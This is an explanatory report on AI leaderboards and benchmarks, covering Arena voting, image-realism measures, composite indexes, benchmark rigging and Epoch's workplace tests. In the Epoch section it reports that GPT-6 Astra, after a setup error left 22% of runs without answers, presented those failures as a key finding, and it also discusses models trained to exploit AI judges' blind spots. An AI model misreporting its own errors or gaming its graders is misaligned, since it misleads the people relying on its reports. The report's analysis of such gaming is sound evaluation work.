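Someone could promote a model by voting for it whenever they recognise it. They might ask the model who made it or learn its writing style. A model with 1,000 votes, half of them wins, would gain 10 points from about 30 extra wins, while one with 27,000 votes would need about 800. If that second model appeared in one contest in 20, the attacker would have to go through about 16,000 contests to see it 800 times, which is tedious for a person but easier for a program.

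*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) cites work by Min and colleagues on how targeted voting can change Arena's rankings. It also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model comes first. This can happen without any cheating, because a small number of ordinary votes can decide the order when the leaders are only a few points apart.

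Arena removes votes from conversations in which the user tried to find out a model's name. These votes were less than 4% of the total in July 2025. Arena also limits how often the most repeated requests can count, and since September 2025 it has excluded people with statistically unusual voting patterns. An attacker who recognises a model by its style, without asking its name, and votes normally the rest of the time would be harder to catch.

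### A company that sells services to the developers it ranks

Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October it raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) grew from $30 million in January to $100 million in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this revenue comes from Arena's paid evaluation service. Arena launched the service in September 2025 to sell AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users.

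Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, so it isn't fully independent, although it said when announcing the October funding that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. This doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, and it has a reason not to, because the leaderboard would soon lose its value if people thought companies could buy their rankings. But Arena decides which models to retire, how often each one appears and when a score stops being preliminary, and any of these decisions could affect a customer.

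Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its voting data, which provides some protection because outsiders can check the calculations for the published part. They can't check the private tests or the unpublished votes.

### Researchers who use rankings they don't trust

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. All eight distrusted leaderboards, but the interviewers concluded that the researchers still used them as a rough guide. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven did a lot of their own testing.

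All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests. They found a vote by a real user easier to understand than a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark, and thought fixed tests were easier for companies to prepare for. Five also mentioned that people could manipulate the votes.

The study is too small to show what researchers in general think. The interviewers recruited eight people through one Canadian university and personal contacts, and six of them were still students. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewers showed everyone examples of both kinds, so some of the preference for voting may have been a first impression. Those five are also unlikely to have been relying on leaderboards, which weakens the finding that all eight used them despite their distrust.

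Seven participants wanted leaderboards to show what the models cost. This is sensible, because the 29th-ranked model wins 44% of its matchups against the first. A user could start with the leaderboard closest to their own work, treat models with overlapping rank spreads as equals, and try the cheapest first.

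## Image generators: measuring how real a picture looks

People who ask which image generator is best may want pictures that look like photographs, match the prompt (the written request), are attractive, or vary from one attempt to the next. Most rankings combine several of these qualities into one number.

Suppose someone asks four models for "a photograph of a red bicycle outside a bakery, with two loaves in the basket". Model A's picture could pass for a phone snapshot, but it has three loaves. Model B draws two loaves, but the bread looks like plastic. Model C's picture is the prettiest, with golden light and a spotless street, but it wouldn't pass for a snapshot. Model D's pictures are unremarkable, but ten requests produce ten different streets, bicycles and kinds of weather, while the other models keep drawing the same street. A bicycle shop might choose C for a poster and B for a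 catalogue.

Realism is also a risk. OpenAI's safety document for *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, an image model released in September 2026, lists "heightened realism" as a new challenge because, without safeguards, it could make deepfakes more convincing.

### Sorting photographs from generated pictures

The most direct way to test realism is to mix photographs with generated pictures and ask people which are which. Suppose viewers call 70% of the photographs and 45% of the generated pictures "real". They are right about 70% of the photographs and 55% of the generated pictures. If the test has equal numbers of each, they are right 62.5% of the time overall, and 50% would mean that they can't tell the two apart.

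Some viewers tend to answer "real" whatever the picture. Someone who does so 80% of the time is right about 80% of photographs and 20% of generated pictures. It would be true to report that 80% of AI pictures fooled this person, but the two rates average 50%, so the viewer has no skill at telling generated pictures from photographs. In a test with 80 photographs and 20 generated pictures, the same viewer would be right 68% of the time. Testers should therefore use equal numbers of photographs and generated pictures or report the two rates separately.

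Psychologists separate skill from habit with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each picture gives the viewer an impression of how real it looks, and that the viewer answers "real" when the impression is above some cut-off. The impressions form one bell curve for photographs and another for generated pictures. The measure is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

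d′ = z(share of photographs called real) − z(share of generated pictures called real)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. In the first example, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so d′ is 0.65. A more suspicious viewer with the same skill might call only 50% of the photographs and 26% of the generated pictures real. This viewer's cut-off is stricter, but d′ is still about 0.65. A d′ of zero means the viewer can't tell generated pictures from photographs.

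### What recent detection studies found

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of generated pictures and 74% of photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. The generated pictures came from diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise. Accuracy varied widely between pictures. Before the researchers excluded some participants for their accuracy, 99% of answers about one full-body image were right, compared with 32% for the most convincing generated picture. For at least one real photograph, only 28% were right. A hand with six fingers can prove that a picture is generated, but photographs rarely contain similar proof that they are real.

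In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested whether people could tell generated pictures from photographs. Over 233 sessions, 165 people judged 20 pictures at a time from a set of 120. The photographs came from a large public collection and the generated pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Average accuracy was 54%, and people improved little with repeated attempts. They took an average of 7.3 seconds per picture, so some might have done better by looking longer.

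Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases and carefully curated the generated pictures, so the gap between about 75% and 54% doesn't show that image generators improved that much during 2025. Pavão's result shows what a person can achieve by picking convincing pictures, which matters for fraud, but it is weaker evidence about a typical picture.

Other research suggests that people are poor at spotting generated content. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, describes a large cross-country study in which people often scored at or below chance with images, audio and text. It also cites research showing that people overestimate their ability. Viewers can score below chance if generated pictures match their idea of a photograph better than real photographs do. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that people in earlier research rated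 synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones.

That portrait study began collecting answers in August 2025, using faces from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Newer models have since overtaken both. On one ranking by votes, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads Imagen 3 by 280 points, so voters should prefer it about 83% of the time. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a further OpenAI version on 4 November 2026, after all of these studies. The 76% detection rate is therefore probably too high for today's best models, though preference votes can't show by how much.

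### The Fréchet distance and its critics

Researchers who train image models can't recruit viewers to judge every version, so many use a formula, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones.

The calculation starts with Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Researchers remove its last layers, so that it turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, instead of naming a category. They then work out the average of each feature and how the features vary together, once for the generated pictures and once for the real ones. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an overview of the field, gives the formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

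FID = |m − m′|² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here m is the average for the generated pictures and m′ is the average for the real ones. C and C′ are the corresponding covariance matrices, tables of how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. A lower FID is better, and a perfect match scores zero.

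With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)². Suppose the real pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Model A's pictures have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so its FID is 1² + 0² = 1. Model B's pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its FID is 0² + 1² = 1. The models get the same score even though model A's pictures are slightly off and model B's are too alike. FID also ignores the prompt, so a model that drew a beautiful cat whenever it was asked for a dog could score well if the real set contained enough cats.

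The overview describes FID as consistent with human judgement, partly because it gets worse when noise is added to the pictures. But *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019) had already argued that FID matches people's sense of realism poorly and is easy to improve without making better pictures. FID also scores a whole set of pictures, often about 100,000, and can't rate a single one.

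Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that one reason for the mismatch is that the features stay close to the categories the network learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If a researcher selects generated pictures so that Inception assigns them the same mix of categories as the real set, FID falls substantially, even though no picture has improved. This can also happen by accident. FastGAN, which was trained with help from an ImageNet network, had an FID about as good as StyleGAN2's, but people rated its pictures as worse.

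FID can also exaggerate the difference between two models. *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025) compared a slow model, which ran its network 79 times for each picture, with a fast copy that ran it once. The slow model had the better FID, but viewers who looked at ten collages of 36 faces from each found it hard to see a meaningful difference, and noticed both realistic and obviously flawed faces in each set. The test was small and run by the fast model's developers, so it is only modest evidence.

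How well FID matches human judgement also depends on which layer of Inception supplies the features. In *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism*, Zhou, Luccioni and colleagues (2019) tested pictures of imaginary floods and got the closest match with an earlier layer, but they still considered FID insufficient on its own. FID is probably most useful for catching gross faults while a developer trains a model. Leading models rarely have such faults, so FID is a poor way to choose between them.

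### Measuring variety separately

A simpler way to measure variety is to repeat a plain request and calculate how often two of the pictures differ. If a model asked for "a car" draws a red one 90% of the time and a blue one 10% of the time, the probability that two of its pictures show different colours is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 18%. For a model that uses five colours equally often, the probability is 80%.

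*DefaultShift* (2026) applied a related method to accelerated models, which generate pictures in fewer steps. Their default colours and backgrounds differed from those of the slower originals, but naming a colour in the prompt sharply reduced the difference. To check the automatic colour labels, the researchers had 15 people label 300 pictures, with three labels per picture. The software was right in 91% of the clear cases. A designer who always specifies colours may never notice the shift, but someone who asks for "a doctor" or "a house" hundreds of times could get pictures that look rather alike.

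### Checking whether a picture matches the prompt

GenEval, a widely used benchmark, tests how well models follow simple prompts such as "Five cars on the street". Software finds the objects in each picture and checks their number, colour and position. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, but the software can miscount.

GenEval is now close to saturated, and many of the remaining failures may be mistakes by its scoring software. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making pictures follow their prompts more closely, had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them, or 83.7%, met the requirements. The paper attributes this to "drift", meaning that GenEval's old software becomes less accurate at judging pictures as new models come out. It therefore takes its main results from GenEval 2, a successor designed to deal with the problem.

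The 83.7% applies only to failed pictures, and GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too. It didn't recheck the pictures that had passed, so the audit could only raise the model's score. TestJack, the audit of coding benchmarks, had the opposite limitation.

### AI judges of pictures

Newer benchmarks often replace the kind of software GenEval uses with a general AI model that can answer questions about a picture. These judges do well when the questions are narrow. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of three people on 348 of 365 pass-or-fail questions, or 95.3%. The people didn't know which model had made the picture or what the judge had answered.

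Some questions require evidence beyond the picture itself. On 117 such questions, the judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time when it had supporting evidence. Without that evidence, a judge may, for example, approve a plausible picture of the wrong building.

Judges agree less on broad questions about quality. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini rate 46 pairs of scientific figures on correctness, structure and adherence to conventions. The correlation between the two judges was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect, and they gave the same rating about half the time. The researchers had not yet collected human ratings, so nobody could say which judge was closer to expert opinion.

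*UniGenBench++* (2025) compared Gemini, acting as an AI judge, with people on 1,200 checks and examined their 168 disagreements. Just over half were about composition or the relations between objects, such as which one is in front. Another 21% involved borderline visual evidence. Human checks are therefore more important when comparing models on crowded scenes than on single objects.

A judge that often errs on single pictures can still rank models in roughly the right order if its errors affect all of them equally. In the same study, a weaker judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. But a model trained to score well with a particular judge may learn to exploit that judge's blind spots, and a benchmark that uses the same judge will then overrate the model. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The three judges in *GenOlympiad* agreed with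 one another more than 96% of the time, slightly more than the main judge agreed with people, so they may share some mistakes.

### Image arenas and their leaders

Image arenas work like Chatbot Arena, but with pictures instead of written answers. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* uses the same kind of scale. These are some of the scores from a version that includes models released in September 2026, with win rates calculated from them:

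| Place | Model | Score (95% margin) | Votes the top model should win against it | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | 1195 ± 9 | – | $210.70 |
| 2 | GPT Image 2.5 Flare (OpenAI) | 1189 ± 9 | 51% | $210.70 |
| 3 | GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 1171 ± 9 | 53% | $211.00 |
| 4 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (SpaceXAI) | 1153 ± 11 | 56% | $60.00 |
| 5 | MAI-Image-2.6 (Microsoft) | 1148 ± 10 | 57% | $38.90 |
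| 6 | Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 1124 ± 8 | 60% | $67.00 |
| 7 | Muse Image (Meta) | 1112 ± 10 | 62% | $10.00 |
| 18 | Qwen-Image-2.1 (Alibaba, open weights) | 1035 ± 10 | 72% | Not available |

The top two models are effectively tied. Muse Image costs less than a twentieth as much as the leader and should still win 38% of their contests.

A newer ranking from Arena (2026), dated 29 November, covers only prompts about art. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst (1422 points) and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst (1418) are practically level. The page lists the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, at "86% of the frontier score". Percentages of a score mean little because the scale has no meaningful zero, but with a gap of that size, the open model would lose about three contests in four.

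The two sites may also be testing different products under similar names. Artificial Analysis lists Sunburst at its maximum setting, which costs about 21 cents a picture. Arena gives Sunburst's median cost as 4 cents, which suggests a lower setting.

New models' scores can change quickly. In late April, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that GPT Image 2 was leading Arena by more than 240 points, enough to win 80% of votes. On 5 May, Arena revised that model's score to reflect its full user base. In the overall ranking Arena (2026) published on 3 June, OpenAI's best model had 1384 ± 6 points and Google's best had 1269 ± 4. That 115-point lead is worth about 66% of votes. OpenAI was still clearly first, but the early scores had apparently overstated its lead.

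Scores from different dates may not be on the same scale. In a mid-2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT Image 2 scored 1339, 168 points more than in the table. The other four models in that version's top five also later dropped by at least 130 points each. A general shift like this doesn't mean that the models got worse. But HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 also fell relative to GPT Image 1.5, from level with it to 85 points behind, and ended up in 28th place.

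Developers still advertise their ranks. On 10 August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a gain of 79 points on Arena over the previous model. The gap between the same two models on Artificial Analysis is 45 points.

These votes don't measure realism directly, because voters see no photograph for comparison and may prefer model C's golden light to model A's snapshot. Arena's category for photorealistic and cinematic pictures comes closer, but it still mixes realism with beauty, because cinematic pictures are often prettier than real life. When Arena (2026) updated the category on 9 April, before GPT Image 2 came out, a Google model led with 1266 points and OpenAI's best was third with 1245. Two months earlier, OpenAI had been first in the overall ranking.

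### Prompts, retries, resolution and hidden rewriting

The choice of prompts can decide which model wins. Of more than 4 million prompts that Arena analysed, about 43% were for photorealistic or cinematic pictures and about 10% were for 3D images. Overall scores therefore depend much more on the first group. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits, while FLUX.2 [dev] did well at product design and text but comparatively badly at portraits.

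Arena also removed about 15% of the prompts because they didn't clearly ask for a picture. One asked for a CV in plain text. After the removal, strong models rose and weak ones fell. If 15% of votes are random and a model wins 70% of the rest, it wins only 67% overall, and its lead shrinks from 147 points to 123.

Developers can make a model look better by showing only its best pictures. If one picture in five can pass for a photograph, someone who makes four has a 59% chance of getting at least one that does, and someone who makes ten has an 89% chance. Some systems automate the selection. *EPIC* compares its method with BoN+NVILA, in which an AI judge picks the best of several attempts. BoN+NVILA scores higher on the original GenEval. Selecting from several attempts is a fair way to make pictures, but it takes more computation, and comparing the results with those of a model that gets one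 attempt is misleading.

Higher resolution sometimes makes little difference. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) includes a February 2026 copy of Arena's ranking, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scores only 4 points higher at 2K resolution (roughly 2,000 pixels across) than in its standard version. But in Arena's November art ranking, Seedream 4.0 is 35th at 2K and 54th through the hosting company fal, though the host's settings may explain some of that gap. On Artificial Analysis, HunyuanImage 3.0 scores 985 when Tencent's own cloud runs it and 944 in another entry. Resolution matters more in tests of whether generated pictures can be told apart from photographs, because if all the photographs are larger, sharpness alone can reveal which are which.

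Some products also rewrite a prompt before drawing the picture. A request for "a dog in a park" may become a paragraph about evening light and a particular lens. The resulting pictures may be prettier, but less varied and further from what the user had in mind. Duke University's article says that GPT Image 2 plans a picture's layout and spelling before drawing it, and attributes the model's lead in April to this planning, but doesn't test that explanation. Since 26 October, Arena's image rankings have also included contests from its Agent Mode, where an AI agent may prepare the request. Visitors can filter for these contests. Rewriting is fair because customers benefit from it too, but it means that a comparison covers whole products. The models may rank differently for a designer who writes long, exact prompts.

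### A fair test for a designer

Suppose a designer wants to choose between two models for a furniture catalogue. The designer should pick 40 prompts from past jobs before seeing what either model does with them. Both models should run at the settings and resolution the designer would pay for, with prompt rewriting left on if it will be on in daily use. Each model should get one attempt per prompt. But if the designer normally makes four pictures and keeps one, each should get four attempts, and someone who doesn't know which model made the pictures should choose which one to keep.

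The designer then gives all the pictures the same size and file type, removes visible marks and file names, and shuffles them. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) is a good example of blind rating. Its raters saw the full prompt with nine anonymous pictures and scored each picture on four dimensions. The researchers then averaged three people's ratings.

Three colleagues or clients can judge the pictures. The realism test should come first, because later questions reveal which pictures are generated. The designer mixes the 80 generated pictures with 80 unpublished photographs of similar furniture and asks whether each one is real or generated. At the pace of Pavão's participants, this takes each person about 20 minutes. The test can detect only large differences between models. If viewers call 45% of a model's 40 pictures real, the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

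Next, the judges check each picture against a short list of what the prompt asked for, such as three chairs or a visible brand name. Then they see the two models' pictures for each prompt side by side, in random order, and choose the one they would use. To test variety, the designer can run a few plain prompts ten times each and count how many results are really different.

For each prompt, the designer should count the majority verdict of the three judges as one result. If one model wins 27 of the 40 prompts, the difference is probably real, because equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. A 24–16 split is much weaker evidence. A close result doesn't prove that two models are equal, because even a model that wins 62% of contests in the long run, as Sunburst does against Muse Image, would reach 27 wins only about three times in ten. Voting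 in an arena is a quicker alternative. When its image arena opened in 2024, Artificial Analysis offered visitors a personal ranking after 30 votes, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. But 30 votes across many models give only a rough ranking, and the prompts aren't the designer's own.

The designer can then compare the cost per usable picture. Suppose 60% of the pictures from a 21-cent model and 40% of those from a 1-cent model are good enough to print. If the designer's time costs $60 an hour and each picture takes 30 seconds to inspect, a usable picture costs about $1.18 from the expensive model and $1.28 from the cheap one. If five seconds is enough to inspect each picture, the cost drops to about 49 cents from the expensive model and 23 cents from the cheap one.

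## Epoch AI and Dartmouth: overall indexes and tests on one's own work

An office that uses one AI model for letters, spreadsheets and research can't learn much from a ranking that covers only code or only pictures. Composite indexes combine many benchmarks into one number, so they are convenient for narrowing the choice. But when the research institute Epoch AI tried several models on its own work in November 2026, two with nearly equal index scores scored 17 percentage points apart.

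### A weighted average of chosen tests

The simplest index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs models on a set of benchmarks and combines the scores. Version 4 of its Intelligence Index, from January 2026, had ten benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: work as an agent, coding, general abilities and scientific reasoning. Version 5 replaced it in October.

No calculation can show that coding should count for exactly a quarter, and a software company and a publisher would reasonably choose different weights. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on writing, while model B scores 70 on coding and 76 on writing:

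| Weight of coding | Weight of writing | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 81.0 | 71.8 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 75.0 | 73.0 | A |
| 30% | 70% | 69.0 | 74.2 | B |

Model A wins whenever coding counts for more than about 44%.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

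The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted the fields where the strongest models matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, although they considered it bad at software engineering. In the same month, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, it was level with Fable on Epoch's index and three points behind on Artificial Analysis's.

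### Epoch's index: linking benchmarks through shared models

Averages are also hard to compare in practice, because few models take all the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Averaging each model's available scores could have ranked a weak model that took only easy tests above a strong one that took hard tests.

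Their method, which Epoch also uses for its Capabilities Index, estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. It assumes that:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

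Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, X and Y. On X, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 73%, which puts Q one unit above P. On Y, Q scores 50% and model R scores 73%, which puts R one unit above Q. Because Q was tested on both benchmarks, R can be compared with P and is two units above it. The formula then predicts that R would score 88% on X, though R was never tested on it.

A computer finds the values that make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models provide few links between benchmarks.

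The index seems to carry more information than most single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

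Since November, Epoch has also calculated how likely one model is to be more capable than another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. A few weeks earlier, in the same publication, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had listed Astra and Opus at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166. A three-point gap can therefore be strong evidence that one model is more capable, at least when both have been tested on many benchmarks. But the 99% is the probability that Astra has greater general capability, as these benchmarks measure it, and not the share of jobs it does better.

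An index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, such as the broken coding tests in SWE-bench. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and found too little information to judge the other four.

### Scores that are higher than expected

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. To see how much it misses, they compared each model's actual score on each benchmark with the score the formula predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves pictures, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for pictures. Google DeepMind paid for the research and two of its employees helped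 write the paper, but the code is public, so others can check the calculation.

The same comparison can serve as a rough check for gaming. If a model's overall ability predicts a score of 73% on a benchmark but it scores 95%, someone should find out why. The model may have memorised the answers or be unusually good at that kind of work, and the formula doesn't show which. Gaming would also be hard to detect if a developer trained on most of the benchmarks, because the model's estimated capability would rise along with its scores.

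### How many benchmarks a developer would have to rig

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to move a model into first place. They treated a leaderboard as an election in which each test is a voter that ranks the models. Training on a test's questions moves the model to the top of that test's ranking, much as a bribe changes a vote. They used published scores and did not look for real cheating.

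The answer depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines its tests. A plain average adds up the scores. A mean win rate instead works out what share of the other models each model beats on each test, and averages those shares. For the typical model, the developer would need to train on this many tests:

| Leaderboard | Plain average | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 (54%) | 22 (92%) |
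| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 (28%) | 44.5 (78%) |

For example, suppose a leaderboard has ten tests, the leader averages 75%, and a developer's model scores 60% on each test. Training the model to score 100% on one test adds 4 points to its average, so doing this on four tests is enough to overtake the leader. If the leaderboard uses win rates instead, the leader might beat 95% of a large field of models on each test, and the developer's model 60%. Training the model to beat the whole field on one test again adds about 4 points, but the developer now has to do this on nine tests to overtake the leader.

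Win rates ignore the size of a lead, so a model that beats its rivals by one point on nine tests and loses by 50 points on the tenth still gets a high win rate. The ranking also depends on which other models are on the list.

The calculation assumes that training on one test leaves the model's other scores unchanged. But training on one coding test might raise the score on another, so a developer could need to train on fewer tests. The figures are also medians over all the models on each leaderboard, many of them weak. A model just behind the leader would usually need a smaller boost. An index is therefore harder to rig than a single benchmark, but not by as much as its number of tests suggests. Keeping some questions secret adds protection, because a developer can't train on questions it doesn't have.

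### FrontierMath: from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

FrontierMath is Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch put a lot of effort into making it last. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% by OpenAI) on a revised version. The newsletter Latent Space called this complete saturation.

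The formula behind Epoch's index shows why a test stops being useful for comparing models once they score near the top. With α set to 1, a model whose capability rises from the benchmark's difficulty level to one unit above it improves its score from 50% to 73%. The same one-unit improvement, from four units above to five, raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a single ambiguous question could hide that gain of about one point.

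In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues that a saturated benchmark isn't a failure. Even a test that models ace on the day of its release, he says, turns a vague impression of their ability into a measurement. This is a good point about what models can do, though it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models that both ace the test. Some benchmarks also last longer than others, and Burnham says GPQA, the science test from late 2023, took about two years to saturate.

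FrontierMath also involves a conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid Epoch to produce it and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch later accepted that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders can't check this.

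Epoch withholds some solutions from OpenAI, including those to 20 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4. A model that had memorised the other 30 solutions and could solve nothing else would score 60%. If the revised tier has a similar split, Astra must have solved nearly all the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have, so memory alone can't explain its score. Access could still have helped OpenAI by showing it what kind of problem to prepare for, an advantage its competitors didn't have.

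Epoch's newer FrontierMath: Open Problems reduces the risk of leaked answers by using questions that mathematicians haven't solved. Each question's contributor writes a program that can check proposed solutions. But few problems are interesting, unsolved and easy to check by computer, and most office work meets none of these criteria.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* instead suggested picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as it improves. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, tried this on his own job, and the AI failed every task.

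In October 2026 Epoch extended the idea to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch graded the results against lists of what it would require from an employee.

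In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When Fable was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, it produced a cluttered one, while a human designer's version was clean and simple.

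Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. A high score can also hide a serious fault, because a report that meets 19 out of 20 requirements scores 95% but is useless if the one it misses is a correct conclusion.

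The next round, published on 17 November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

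A likely reason for the 17-point gap is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks a computer can grade, while much of Epoch's work needs judgement about what matters. Chance may also have contributed. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the average gap across October's 11 tasks would be about 13 points, and Fable's lead would probably be real. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 20 points, and the lead could be luck.

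The tasks and standards also come from a single employer. An insurance company might find the gap smaller, or find GPT-6.2 Astra ahead. Scores are also hard to compare over time, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping such a task lowers a model's average. If a model scored 100% on one task and averaged 65% on the other 11, removing the mastered task would lower its average from about 68% to 65%.

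### Dartmouth's comparison of two campus models

Dartmouth, an American university, offers several models through a service called Dartmouth Chat. In August 2026 someone there agreed to write a post comparing them, and after days of research concluded that no single model was best. The post, *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, shows readers how to compare two open-weight models that run on the university's own computers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. It uses published scores and reports no tests of its own.

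For coding, Dartmouth chose SciCode, on which Gemma scores 43.4% and GPT-OSS 38.8%. Choosing a mathematics test was harder because the comparison website listed only one and had no result for Gemma. The developers' own documents had three tests in common. Dartmouth rejected a multilingual knowledge test as too broad and a school mathematics competition because its questions change every year. That left GPQA Diamond, on which Gemma scores 84.3% and GPT-OSS 80.1%.

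This is a sensible way to search, but it produced weak evidence. GPQA Diamond is a science test, so it measures mathematics only indirectly. Gemma led by about eight of its 198 questions. Without a question-by-question comparison of the answers, the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is roughly 7.5 points, so the models could easily be equally good.

Dartmouth also argues that developers haven't gamed SciCode, because even the best models score below 65% and the scores are well spread out. These scores show that the test isn't saturated, but they don't rule out contamination, because a model could have risen from 35% to 43% by memorising a few answers.

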